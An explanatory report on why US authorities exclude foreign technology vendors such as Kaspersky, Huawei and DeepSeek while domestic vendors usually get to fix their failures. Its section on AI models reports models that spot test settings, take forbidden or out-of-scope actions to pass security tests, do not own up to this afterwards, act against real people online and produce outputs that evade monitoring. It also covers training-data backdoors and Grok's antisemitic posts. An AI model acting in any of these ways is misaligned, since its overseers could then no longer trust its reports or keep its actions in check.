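# Why Governments Exclude Foreign Technology Vendors Readily but Rarely Exclude Domestic Ones

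## What does it mean for a government to exclude a technology vendor?

Governments run largely on software and equipment made by private companies, and they occasionally order one company's products off their systems. In the United States, these orders have mainly targeted foreign vendors. Federal officials acted against the antivirus software of the Russian company Kaspersky, the network equipment of the Chinese manufacturer Huawei and the apps of the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek because of who might control them, mostly without public proof that the products had done harm. When American suppliers have had serious, well-documented failures, officials have usually told them to fix the product and kept using it.

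### From not buying to a ban on sales

The mildest thing a government can do is buy from someone else. An agency compares bids and signs with a competitor. Nobody issues an order, the losing vendor can bid again next year, and other agencies can ignore the decision. This is not exclusion if exclusion means a government order that bars a named vendor or product.

Blocking an app on official devices is the lightest measure that counts as exclusion. Congress did this to TikTok, the video app developed by the Chinese company ByteDance, in a spending law for 2023, and several agencies have done the same to DeepSeek's apps. The public can still use the apps. Because such apps are usually free, there is often no contract to cancel, and agencies only have to change a setting on their phones.

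An order to remove a product is more disruptive, because it covers things that agencies have already bought and built into their work. One example is the 2017 order against Kaspersky, *BOD 17-01*, which the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps online. It was a binding operational directive, a compulsory cybersecurity instruction from the Department of Homeland Security to civilian federal agencies. Agencies had 30 days to find every Kaspersky-branded product on their systems and report how many machines ran it, and 60 days to write a removal plan. Each plan had to list the security functions that would be lost, any proposed replacements, and the costs. At 90 days, agencies had to start removing the products, then report progress every 30 days until none remained. The order did not cover national security systems or Kaspersky code inside other companies' products.

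Contractors do much of the government's computing, which a ban on agencies' own machines would not cover. Part 40 of the *FAR Overhaul*, the rewritten Federal Acquisition Regulation that governs most federal buying, therefore forbids agencies to contract with companies that "operate, provide, and/or use" certain products. The list covers TikTok, Kaspersky (including components inside other products), drones from listed foreign makers, and telecommunications and surveillance equipment from Huawei, ZTE and three other Chinese firms. Every technology vendor Part 40 names is foreign. It also covers anything barred by an order under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), which lets officials bar a named source without going back to Congress. Officials did not publish an order until September 2025, according to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under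 the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025). Contractors then had to check whether they had supplied or used the products it covered in their federal work, and report it if they had.

The practical effect of an exclusion depends heavily on what counts as "use" of a product. A FASCSA order covers use in performing the government contract, according to the National Law Review, while the Huawei and ZTE provision (Section 889 of the 2019 defence authorisation act) covers a broader range of uses. Under Section 889, a company may have to remove Huawei equipment from an office that does no federal work. An agency that cannot do without a product covered by a FASCSA order can ask the official who issued the order for a waiver, if it gives a compelling reason and describes what else it will do to reduce the risk.

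The strongest measure is a ban on all sales. In 2024, seven years after the removal order, the Department of Commerce barred Kaspersky from selling antivirus or other cybersecurity products in the United States or to US persons. This extended the exclusion beyond government purchasing to homes and private businesses.

### Suspension and debarment

Federal agencies also have an older way to exclude a company, based on suspected or proven misconduct. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Procurement Debarment and Suspension of Government Contractors*, an agency can suspend a contractor that is suspected of or indicted for certain offences, such as fraud in winning or performing a public contract, bribery, embezzlement and false statements. It can debar a contractor after a conviction, a civil judgment or its own finding of misconduct. Either exclusion normally applies across the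 whole executive branch while it lasts.

Under *Subpart 9.4* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, agencies may suspend or debar a company only to protect the government, "and not for purposes of punishment". Misconduct is treated as evidence about whether the company can be a responsible supplier now, so the official weighs whether it reported the problem itself, cooperated with investigators, disciplined the people responsible and changed its controls. Even where grounds for debarment exist, the official may decline to debar the company or settle for an agreement that restricts its conduct. Contracts already running may continue.

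A debarred company can therefore earn its way back, and a company under a supply chain order may have no way to do so. Part 40 tells agencies what to treat as information about supply chain risk, and the items include foreign ownership and the "legal regime" of the country where a supplier has its headquarters. No ethics training or new management will move a company out of Moscow or Shenzhen. (The same list has items that apply to anyone, such as a system's vulnerabilities and the capacity to mitigate them, so it isn't simply a test of nationality.)

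An American supplier whose product fails through carelessness fits neither procedure well, because it has committed no fraud and no foreign government backs it. That gap probably explains a fair part of the difference in how governments treat foreign and domestic vendors, whatever their motives.

### Why software vendors need continuing trust

A government continues to deal with a software vendor after the purchase, as it would not with the maker of a desk, so officials care who the vendor is as well as how the product performed when they bought it.

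CISA's *Defending Against Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2021) explains that customers are exposed partly because many products need privileged access, which lets them read and change things that ordinary programs cannot. Antivirus, remote access and IT management tools are the usual examples, and they tend to be installed on every machine in a network, including the servers that control the others. Products also often request more access than they need, and customers often accept the default without looking into it.

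The other reason is that the product has to stay in contact with the vendor's network to receive updates. Whoever controls that channel can send the customer a malicious update, or withhold a genuine one and leave a known security hole open. The product can also send information back. CISA cites phones sold in the United States in 2016 with a foreign company's software that collected call and text histories and contact details and sent them to a foreign server every 72 hours.

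A customer can't safely avoid relying on a vendor by declining its updates, because attackers have long exploited known flaws that organisations failed to patch. Yet CISA's *Securing the Software Supply Chain* (2023) points out that attacks through suppliers undermine trust in the patching systems that are supposed to guard against such exploits.

A clean inspection gives only limited assurance, because inspectors can examine only the current version of a program, and next month's update will change it. An American antivirus product and a Russian one may require the same access and pass the same tests, but an official could still reasonably treat them differently, because the tests can't show who will write the updates or under whose laws.

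### How an AI model differs

All of this applies to AI models too. Many run on the vendor's servers, so the vendor receives every question and document the customer submits and can change the model without the customer installing anything. AI models also add a difficulty that ordinary software has to a much smaller degree, if at all.

Programmers write ordinary software as instructions, so if it misbehaves, someone with the source code can in principle find and change the lines responsible. Developers train an AI model by running huge amounts of data through a network of simple connected units, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections when the output is wrong. The result is a very large file of numbers. No programmer chose those numbers individually, and people generally cannot tell what the model will do by reading them, which is why models are called black boxes. The *International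 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes the inner workings of models as still "poorly understood". In a passage that Computer Weekly quoted, it says new capabilities and behaviours are often difficult to predict, "even for developers".

A small experiment in the same survey shows how training can go wrong. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place during training. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It wasn't programmed to do this, and its behaviour in training had given no hint of the problem, because getting the coin and going to that spot had produced the same movements.

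Researchers can examine a model's internals, but their techniques fall well short of a code review, so buyers rely heavily on testing. But according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use. A model's good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how it will behave in real use if the model can detect the test.

### Defect, compromise and misalignment

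When a product does something it shouldn't, there are three quite different things that may have gone wrong.

A product may have a defect, meaning an honest mistake by the people who built it or set it up. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, reported an example from its cybersecurity testing in 2026. The testers told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the system and left it connected to the open internet.

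A vendor's product may have been compromised, meaning that someone deliberately tampered with it. In the SolarWinds attack, which the security firm FireEye uncovered in December 2020, intruders broke into the server where SolarWinds, an American company, assembled its network management software. They inserted a backdoor, a hidden way in, and the company's routine updates carried it to customers, including government agencies.

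Or the product may be an AI model that is misaligned, meaning that it tends to act on goals or habits its developers and users did not intend, even though nobody tampered with it. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models cheated on its cybersecurity tests. It defined cheating as taking an out-of-scope or expressly forbidden action to reach the goal, and every model it tested tried this at least some of the time. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives rates of 12.6% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The models often failed to admit cheating when questioned afterwards, though AISI noted that "cheating" need not imply an intent to deceive. In a more serious incident later that month, AISI found that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs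 of a single test.

Misalignment is arguably a kind of defect, since it too starts with developers getting something wrong, but the two are worth separating because their remedies differ. With a defect, the customer waits for the vendor's patch and installs it. The remedy for a compromise depends on who did the tampering. If outsiders broke in, the vendor can throw them out and rebuild. If the vendor did it, or its government made it do so, the patch would come from the same people as the attack, and removing the vendor's product is the only remedy that makes much sense. A misaligned model has no intruder to throw out and often no faulty line of code to rewrite. The developer can train it further, but some attempts to penalise bad behaviour have instead produced models whose outputs evade the monitoring, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

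It can also be hard to tell what kind of problem an agency has found. Suppose a model sometimes discloses documents it should have kept private. An engineer may have set the permissions wrongly. Someone may have planted material in the training data so that a particular phrase triggers the disclosure. Or training may have produced the behaviour unintentionally. In ordinary software, investigators can often identify the cause by finding the code responsible. With a model, they may have little evidence besides its behaviour, which could be the same in all three cases. A single episode can also involve more than one problem. In Anthropic's tests, the stray internet connection was a plain mistake, but what Claude did once it was online is a question about alignment.

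Much of what follows depends on which of the three an official believes is present. This belief may matter more than which one is actually present, because officials have to decide before the investigation ends.

### How far the generalisation holds

"Foreign" here refers to companies from only some countries. The vendors that Part 40 names are Chinese or Russian, while federal agencies routinely buy from firms in allied countries.

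Governments do sometimes exclude domestic vendors. The US government routinely debars American companies. In March 2026 the Pentagon went further and designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which Quartz reported was the first time an American company had received that label. Courts have since split over the designation, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

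Exclusions of foreign vendors are also more visible in the public record than those of domestic ones. A removal order against a foreign vendor usually makes news, while an agency dissatisfied with an American supplier can let the contract expire and buy elsewhere without issuing an order or announcing its decision. Not every formal order is public either, since Part 40 provides for FASCSA orders that do not appear in the government's contracting database. Domestic vendors may well lose more business over their failures than a list of exclusion orders would suggest, but outsiders cannot easily tell how much more.

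## What grounds were given for removing Kaspersky, Huawei and DeepSeek?

Kaspersky's case has by far the fullest public record of the three, because the company sued and the government had to file its reasoning in court. For Huawei and DeepSeek, officials have mostly published their conclusions and less of the reasoning behind them.

### Kaspersky: the removal order

Eugene Kaspersky founded Kaspersky Lab in 1997 and runs it from Moscow. By 2017 the company claimed more than 400 million users, including a few US agencies. *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States* (2018), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia opinion that dismissed the company's lawsuits, recounts how quickly it fell out of favour with the government. In May 2017 six heads of US intelligence agencies told a Senate committee that they would not be comfortable with Kaspersky products on their own computers. In July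 the General Services Administration, which arranges contracts that other agencies can use, removed the company from its list of pre-approved vendors. That month Eugene Kaspersky wrote to the Department of Homeland Security offering any information an investigation might need. The department replied in August that it would be in touch, but the company heard nothing more until the removal order of 13 September.

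Elaine Duke, then Acting Secretary of Homeland Security, gave six grounds for the Kaspersky order. Three concerned the software. Agencies were using it, and Kaspersky planned to sell them more. Like all antivirus software, it had broad access to files and elevated privileges. It also automatically sent data from customers' machines to servers in Russia or accessible from there. The other three grounds concerned the Russian government. It had attacked US government systems before and would probably do so again. Kaspersky and its officials had ties to that government, particularly to its intelligence services. Russian law allowed those services to "request or compel assistance" from Kaspersky and to intercept communications crossing Russian networks.

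The argument about privileges is especially strong for security software. According to the department's analysts, whoever controlled the product could tamper with updates, extract a file on the pretext of checking it for malware, or alter the program to ignore a particular piece of malware. A customer watching the program would have trouble telling any of this from normal operation.

The discussion of Russian law in the department's memorandum concentrated on the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. The FSB could compel companies to help with its work, place its own officers inside them (with the company's consent) and require them to include equipment it wanted. Kaspersky also needed FSB licences and certificates to do business, so the agency could make cooperation a condition of granting a licence.

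The evidence about personal ties was weaker. It included reports that Eugene Kaspersky had graduated from a KGB-sponsored institute, had worked for the Russian Ministry of Defence and was still close to intelligence officers. Many American security firms also employ former intelligence staff, and such a background doesn't show that anyone is taking orders. But the department's argument didn't depend much on these ties, because they matter much less if the FSB can compel a company to help.

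### Whether anyone had to prove misuse

The law allows a binding operational directive against a "known or reasonably suspected" threat, vulnerability or risk, as the department's cybersecurity chief told Congress (Manfra (2017), in *Implementation of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) Binding Operational Directive*). The department therefore did not have to prove that Kaspersky or the Russian government had misused the software. Duke wrote that the risks "exist regardless of whether" anyone had already used the products maliciously. She was concerned that the Russian government could exploit the access the products gave, with or without Kaspersky's help. The department did not trust the software enough to leave it in place, and Manfra described the choice of an antivirus product as a decision "ultimately based in trust".

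Newspapers reported allegations of actual misuse in October 2017, several weeks after the removal order. They said Russian hackers had used Kaspersky's software to locate classified files on the home computer of someone who worked for the National Security Agency. Kaspersky replied that its software had collected the files as suspected malware and that the company had then deleted them. Duke had also seen classified information that she said supported her decision, so outsiders can't judge how strong the whole case was.

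Kaspersky Lab (2017) denied the allegations in a statement issued on the day of the order, objecting that nobody had publicly presented credible evidence and that officials were treating a private company as "guilty until proven innocent". It argued that the Russian surveillance laws in question applied to telecoms companies and internet providers, and that it was neither. It also said that more than 85% of its revenue came from outside Russia, so helping a government to spy would have been disastrous for its business. In its later lawsuit, the company complained that the department's evidence consisted overwhelmingly of uncorroborated news reports, and pointed out that Manfra had admitted under questioning that the government had no conclusive evidence of the company facilitating a breach.

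Most of these replies did not address the department's argument. Kaspersky defended its past conduct, but the department was worried that Russia might force the company to help it spy in the future. Even proof that Kaspersky had never done so would not have removed that worry. The objection about Russian law did address the argument, and the department commissioned a report on it from Peter Maggs, a law professor at the University of Illinois. Maggs concluded that the FSB could use companies like Kaspersky with or without their consent. Duke confirmed the order on 6 December without changing it.

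Removing Kaspersky products cost little. Fourteen agencies reported finding them, and some removed them before the deadline. The U.S. District Court put the value of all active federal licences at under $54,000, about 0.03% of the company's annual US sales. Acting Homeland Security Secretary Elaine Duke had rejected debarment because it would have stopped future contracts only temporarily and left the installed software running.

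### Kaspersky: from the defence act to the sales ban

Congress made the ban permanent within days. Section 1634 of the defence act for fiscal 2018, which the president signed in December 2017, prohibited every part of the federal government from using Kaspersky hardware, software or services starting on 1 October 2018. The section had none of the directive's exemptions and applied to anything Kaspersky had developed "in whole or in part". When the company challenged the act, Tatel (2018) wrote for the appeals court in *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* that Congress need not wait for distant threats "to cause empirically provable consequences".

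The 2024 sales ban rested on a different legal power. A 2019 executive order lets the Department of Commerce block technology transactions with companies under the jurisdiction of a foreign adversary, meaning a government that US regulations list as hostile. According to Crowell & Moring's *Growing Technology Supply Chain Risks* (2024), Commerce had never used that power to ban a supplier before. The Justice Department asked for a review in August 2021, and Commerce signed its decision almost three years later, in June 2024.

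The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) gives reasons closely resembling those of 2017: Russian jurisdiction, access to sensitive data, and the ability to install malware or withhold updates. The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, added that the software runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, from which a program can reach everything else on the device. It judged Kaspersky's products by "whether they can be used strategically to cause harm to the United States", and set aside how well they stop viruses.

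By this time Kaspersky had tried to reduce the risk by processing threat data from North American users on servers in Switzerland. It had also offered the Commerce Department technical safeguards and changes to its US operations and staffing. The Bureau of Industry and Security rejected all of these measures as insufficient because employees in Russia would still have had access to the technical systems, and the company's leaders could change its internal data policies at any time. A guarantee against malicious code would not have been enough either, because Kaspersky knew which devices ran which vulnerable programs and could have passed that information to Russian hackers. The bureau also noted that the company did not dispute its obligation to comply with FSB requests. In 2017 Kaspersky had insisted that the surveillance laws did not apply to it.

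Kaspersky probably could not have satisfied the Commerce Department without completely cutting its American business off from Russia.

Kaspersky could not sign new American customers for the banned products after 20 July 2024 or send updates to existing ones after 29 September. Crowell & Moring noted that people who kept the software faced no penalty, only the risk of running it without updates. Kaspersky could still sell threat reports, training and purely informational advice. That exemption fits the official explanation well, because a written report gives its author no access to the reader's computer. Other measures taken the week the ban was announced went beyond preventing access. Commerce restricted exports to three Kaspersky companies, and the Treasury sanctioned 12 senior Kaspersky staff. Kaspersky wound down its American business that summer.

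### Huawei: the purchasing ban and the barred list

Huawei, based in Shenzhen, is one of the world's largest makers of equipment for phone and internet networks. The House Intelligence Committee recommended in 2012 that government systems exclude Huawei components, and Congress banned them in 2018 through Section 889 of the defence act for fiscal 2019.

Since August 2019, Section 889 has barred agencies from buying systems in which the listed Chinese equipment is a substantial or essential component, and since August 2020 it has also barred them from contracting with companies that use such systems themselves. The law exempts services that connect to someone else's network, such as roaming, since no American company can control what equipment a foreign phone network runs on. It also exempts equipment that cannot redirect users' traffic or expose its contents, which shows that Congress was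 worried about equipment that could do either.

In 2019 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, barred private carriers from spending its subsidies on equipment from any company it judged a national security threat. In 2020 it formally designated Huawei and ZTE as such companies, citing their close ties to the Chinese Communist Party and military, and Chinese law that obliges companies to cooperate with the intelligence services. Homeland Security had made nearly the same argument about Kaspersky's antivirus software. If a manufacturer maintains and updates the equipment that carries a country's calls, its home government could force it to copy them, divert them or cut them off.

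In March 2020, a few months before those designations, Congress told the FCC to publish a list of barred equipment, the Covered List. The first version, in 2021, included Huawei, and the FCC added Kaspersky in 2022. At first a listing mainly affected subsidies, but since late 2022 the FCC has also refused to authorise new Huawei telecoms equipment, which keeps it off the American market. In July 2026 the commission announced plans to extend the list to components of listed equipment, according to Law360's *FCC Wants To Extend Covered List's Reach To Components*.

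There was little public evidence that Huawei had spied on Americans. Techdirt's *Congress Still Trying To Fund Plan To Rip Huawei Gear Out* (2024), an opinion piece, describes the accusation of mass spying as made "without much in the way of public evidence". In 2020 US officials told the *Wall Street Journal* that Huawei could secretly enter phone networks through the interfaces that manufacturers build in for police wiretaps, but they did not publish the intelligence behind the claim. Huawei denied the claim. It says its employees own it and that it has never spied for any government, and it sued over Section 889 and lost. As with Kaspersky, the official case did not depend on a proven incident, so Huawei's denials could do little to rebut it.

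### What it has cost to replace Huawei equipment

Removing Huawei from American networks has been far harder than removing Kaspersky from agencies' computers. Many small carriers, often in rural areas, had bought Huawei equipment because it was cheap, and they could not afford to replace it. The same March 2020 law, the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act, set up a programme to pay them to remove, destroy and replace Huawei and ZTE equipment. People in the industry call it "rip and replace".

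Congress initially provided $1.9 billion to reimburse carriers, but the FCC approved cost estimates totaling $4.98 billion, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). In 2022 the FCC could therefore offer carriers only 39.5% of their approved costs. Congress did not close the gap until December 2024, when it let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion from the Treasury. The FCC repaid the loan in 2026 after a radio spectrum auction brought in $3.572 billion in winning bids (Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury after Spectrum Auction*), so phone companies bidding for airwaves covered much of the cost.

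Progress picked up once the money arrived. By December 2025 the FCC had received final certifications for 13 of the 126 main projects, meaning the carrier had removed, replaced and disposed of all the equipment covered. By 15 June 2026 the number was 53, or 42%. Most carriers had been due to finish by 8 May, and most of those that missed the date received extensions after showing that the delay was not their fault. The FCC attributes the delays over the years to the early lack of money, slow deliveries, labour shortages and bad weather. By the end of May it had approved $1.49 billion in claims, about 30% of the approved estimates, but the total will rise because carriers submit claims after doing the work. The FCC had granted further extensions by September, when two members of Congress proposed closer oversight of the Covered List (Neenan (2026), in *Guthrie, Pallone Introduce Bill to Increase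 Oversight of FCC Covered List*).

Eight years after Congress barred agencies from buying Huawei equipment, dozens of American carriers had still not certified that they were rid of it. If officials thought the equipment was as dangerous as they said, they tolerated the danger for a long time while they worked out who would pay to remove it. The barred list has also left some other routes into American networks open. *House probe finds gaps in U.S. effort to remove Chinese telecom risks* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a House investigation found Chinese telecoms firms had kept footholds there despite federal crackdowns.

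### DeepSeek: the first bans and bills

DeepSeek, a Chinese company backed by the hedge fund High Flyer, became famous in January 2025, when it released a model that performed close to the best American ones and its free app topped the download charts. Within days, the US Navy told its personnel not to use the app, NASA blocked it, and Texas barred it from state devices. New York and Virginia did the same in February.

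The main reason for removing DeepSeek at this stage was that the Chinese authorities could demand its users' data. Its privacy policy said that it stored their information on servers in China. Researchers at the security firm Feroot also found code in the website's login process that could connect to China Mobile, a state-owned carrier that the FCC had already barred from the American market. They saw no data going there in their tests. This evidence is modest, but it is better than anything officials had published about Huawei, because outsiders could examine the code.

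Two bills followed in 2025. The No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act, introduced in February, would have kept the app off federal devices. The broader No Adversarial AI Act, introduced in June, would have required officials to keep a list of AI from foreign adversaries that agencies could not use. Neither had become law by December, when Congress passed the defence act for fiscal 2026, which included two provisions on DeepSeek.

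### Sections 1532 and 6604

Section 1532, reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, gave the Secretary of Defense 30 days, until mid-January 2026, to require the removal of "covered artificial intelligence" from the department's systems and devices. The term covers any AI developed by DeepSeek or High Flyer, as well as AI from any entity that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it holds at least a 20% stake. Contractors may not use such AI in performing a Pentagon contract, but the section does not stop them from using it elsewhere in their business, a point on which Section 889 is stricter about Huawei equipment.

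The section is much weaker for all other companies. Its definition of a "covered artificial intelligence company" includes any AI company that is based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, that those countries control or influence without adequate safeguards, or that is on certain US government lists. But the Secretary only has to "consider" issuing guidance to remove such a company's AI, and only where the Secretary finds that it threatens national security. Contractors are barred from using these companies' AI only if the Secretary issues that guidance. Another Chinese developer's model therefore stays permitted until the Secretary acts against it. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) and WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* omit this distinction and describe Section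 1532 as prohibiting AI from the four countries generally.

The Secretary can waive the prohibitions case by case for scientific research, for testing and analysis needed for national security, for counterterrorism, counterintelligence and other military operations, or for "mission critical functions", a category that could cover a great deal. The Secretary must take steps to reduce the risks of each waiver, but decides which steps are necessary.

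Section 6604, which deals with the intelligence agencies, is narrower. It gave the Director of National Intelligence 60 days to write standards requiring the removal of "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service" from national security systems, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*. It covers only national security systems, including those that contractors and others run for the agencies, and doesn't mention High Flyer or other Chinese companies. The standards had to include exceptions for national security purposes and research, with rules for reducing the risk when an agency used one.

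The wording of Section 6604 may leave a gap. DeepSeek publishes many of its models as files that anyone can download and run on their own computers. Section 1532 plainly covers these models because it applies to any AI that DeepSeek developed. Section 6604 refers to an application or service, and an agency lawyer could argue that a downloaded model running on the agency's own servers is neither.

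### The civilian order of 2026

Neither section applies to civilian agencies such as the Treasury or the Department of Education. The Department of Homeland Security issued an order covering them in late July 2026, but the public did not learn of it until a notice appeared on 19 October (TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*). Much less is public about how the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies have carried out the sections that apply to them.

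SecurityWeek's *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems* (2026) reports that the civilian order requires agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and third-party products and services "developed using DeepSeek". The Chinese government objected publicly the day after the notice appeared. The order doesn't affect private computers or personal use.

Reports differ on the department's reasons for banning DeepSeek. *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that it cited data protection and the risk of malware. Slashdot's *US Bans DeepSeek From Government Use* (2026), which summarises a BBC report, says the department did not specify the security threats behind its decision. Both could be true if the department named general worries without describing a particular threat. Either way, it has told the public far less than it did about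 its 2017 decision on Kaspersky, for which the six grounds and the company's objections to them eventually became public.

The reference to third-party products stretches the original argument about data. Suppose an American company downloads a DeepSeek model, adapts it and runs it on a server in Virginia. Nothing an agency types into that product has to go to China, so the privacy policy that prompted the first bans is beside the point. The remaining worry is about what DeepSeek may have put into the model during training, such as a backdoor that makes it write insecure code when it sees a certain phrase. Nobody can rule that out by reading the model's numbers. Nobody has publicly shown that it happened, either. (The government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has raised a separate concern, that attackers can manipulate DeepSeek's models more easily than American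 ones.)

The order is also difficult to carry out. Administrators could search for Kaspersky's software by name, but a product built on DeepSeek may not be labelled as such. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes tracking such products as a major challenge. The phrase "developed using DeepSeek" could also be read to include ordinary software that a programmer wrote with DeepSeek's help, which would be nearly impossible to trace.

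### The common pattern

In all three cases, officials based the removal on what a hostile state could do with the product. Each vendor had privileged access to something valuable, a hostile state could force the vendor to abuse that access, and the government could buy from other vendors. Officials did not think they had to wait for harm under those conditions, and the courts agreed in Kaspersky's case.

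Of the three vendors, Kaspersky fits the pattern best because its software had deep access and cheap alternatives. Huawei's equipment also had alternatives, but the cost of installing them delayed its removal for years. DeepSeek's access varies most, since its app sends everything to China but a downloaded model needs no connection to the company. An American supplier can easily have the same access as any of these vendors and may have competitors ready to replace it, but a hostile government does not normally have legal power over it.

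| | Kaspersky | Huawei | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Privileged access** | Runs in the core of the operating system, can read every file and receives constant updates | Carries calls and data, and depends on the maker for updates | The app sends users' text to the company; a downloaded model need not, but could contain a backdoor |
| **Hostile state able to compel the vendor** | Russia, through the FSB's legal powers and its control of licences | China, through laws requiring cooperation with the intelligence services | China, through the same laws |
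| **Available substitute** | Many rival products; federal licences were worth under $54,000 | Equipment from other makers, at an approved cost of $4.98 billion for small carriers | American models, including stronger ones |
| **Need to show past harm** | None: a "reasonably suspected" risk was enough for the directive, and Congress then named the company | None: Congress named the company | None: Congress named the company, and the civilian order followed without public proof of harm |

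## What happens when a domestic vendor's product fails?

On 13 December 2020, the Department of Homeland Security told civilian agencies to take SolarWinds' Orion off their networks, as it had done with Kaspersky's products in 2017. Russia's foreign intelligence service had put a backdoor in Orion's updates, yet agencies could start using the product again in less than four weeks. Kaspersky had lost its federal business over the mere possibility of Russian access.

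### SolarWinds and Ivanti: disconnect, rebuild, reconnect

CISA's *Emergency Directive 21-01* used the same threshold as the Kaspersky order, a "known or reasonably suspected" threat. Agencies had to disconnect the affected versions of Orion immediately, which was the only way CISA knew to contain the attack at that point. They also had to treat every machine that Orion monitored as compromised and report any signs of the backdoor to CISA by noon the next day. CISA told agencies not to reinstall Orion without its approval, even if SolarWinds issued a patch.

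On 6 January 2021, CISA (2021) set the terms for bringing Orion back. Agencies willing to "accept the risk" had to install a new version and tighten their security settings. The National Security Agency (NSA) had examined that version and confirmed the malicious code was gone. Before installing it, an agency that had run a backdoored version had to show, by forensic analysis, that the intruders had not gone on to exploit the backdoor. If they had, the machines stayed disconnected and the agency had to consult CISA.

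CISA warned that agencies using the repaired product could still be at risk, because the intruders had had long, covert access to the system SolarWinds used to build Orion and were probably well placed to find other flaws in the code. Each agency had to weigh that danger against the benefits of the software. SolarWinds wanted the intruders out, and no American law would oblige it to let them back in, so officials could defend treating it differently from Kaspersky, even though the Russians still knew whatever they had learned about Orion's code.

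Ivanti, a Utah-based company, makes gateways that let staff reach an organisation's internal network from outside. CISA issued its first directive about flaws in them on 19 January 2024, but attackers found ways around the recommended fixes. On 31 January, CISA's *Supplemental Direction V1* gave agencies until the end of 2 February to disconnect the products. The same document let agencies reconnect a device after resetting it to its factory state, rebuilding it with an upgraded software version, and replacing any passwords, keys and certificates that the attackers might have seen. Agencies also had to treat user accounts associated with the gateways as compromised. CISA later confirmed that it had taken two of its own systems offline after intruders got in through Ivanti products.

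Both American products came off government networks faster than the Russian one. Agencies had 90 days before they had to start removing Kaspersky software, compared with about two days for Ivanti's gateways and none for Orion. Officials evidently regarded a domestic failure as at least as urgent, but fixable, and neither emergency order stopped agencies from buying more of the vendor's products afterwards.

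### Microsoft: a damning report and more business

In 2023, hackers working for the Chinese government used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge logins to the company's email service. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department, according to Urgent Communications' *Microsoft Exchange state-linked hack entirely preventable, cyber review board finds*. Agencies had nothing to disconnect, because the hackers got in through Microsoft's own cloud.

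The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts that Homeland Security set up to study major incidents, published its report on the intrusion in April 2024. *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack* (Schneier, 2024) reproduces its main findings. The Board blamed the intrusion on a "cascade" of avoidable errors by Microsoft and judged the company's security culture "inadequate". It urged Microsoft to publish a plan for fundamental reforms, but had no power to order any. CISA issued two further emergency directives about Microsoft email systems, in April 2024 and August 2025, and neither required agencies to stop using Microsoft products.

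FedRAMP, the federal programme that vets cloud services for agencies, had been examining GCC High, a version of Microsoft's cloud for sensitive government data. In late 2024 its reviewers complained that poor security documentation left them with a "lack of confidence" in their ability to assess the system, ProPublica found in a 2026 investigation. FedRAMP authorised it anyway. The approval carried a kind of "buyer beware" notice for agencies and helped Microsoft expand a government business worth billions of dollars, according to a passage from the investigation quoted in *On Microsoft's Lousy Cloud Security* (Schneier, 2026).

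The reviewers could not establish that GCC High was secure, though they had not shown that it was insecure. Officials had treated the same sort of uncertainty about Kaspersky as a reason to remove its product, but they passed the uncertainty about Microsoft's product on to the customer.

### AI tools blocked over data leaks

American AI products have also been formally blocked, mostly because of where they send data. In March 2024 the House of Representatives' Chief Administrative Officer, who runs its computing, barred congressional staff from using Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot. The House's cybersecurity office had concluded that Copilot might leak House data to unapproved cloud services. This was a real exclusion, because an official named a product and ordered it off government machines. The ban covered the commercial version, and Microsoft replied that it was already working on tools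 that would meet government security requirements.

The block lasted about 18 months. In September 2025 Speaker Mike Johnson announced that the House would begin giving staff a version of Copilot with stronger legal and data protections. Officials had handled other tools similarly. In 2023 the House allowed staff to use only the paid version of ChatGPT, and required them to turn on its privacy settings and keep sensitive data out of it. That year the US Space Force also paused its personnel's use of web-based AI tools while it worked out how to protect its data.

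The early bans on DeepSeek's app were also based on where users' data went. Microsoft could resolve this concern by keeping House data on servers that the House approved, but Kaspersky's similar move to Swiss servers did not satisfy the Commerce Department. This remedy only works if officials trust the company that operates the servers.

### Grok: the lost deal

Grok is a different case because the complaints concern how the model itself behaves. It is a chatbot made by xAI, which Elon Musk founded, and it also replies to users on Musk's social network, X. In July 2025 it began posting antisemitic remarks there and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed a software update, which it said was separate from the underlying language model. On that account, the episode was caused by a reversible defect, which engineers then fixed.

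The posts came at a bad time for xAI. The General Services Administration (GSA) had met with the company on 4 June, and a reseller's website carried an xAI service agreement whose file name marked it as approved by GSA on 26 June. FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic announced cheap governmentwide deals that August, but xAI did not. It also reports that the reseller's listing for federal customers disappeared and that GSA left Grok out of USAi, a new platform where federal employees could try AI models from several companies.

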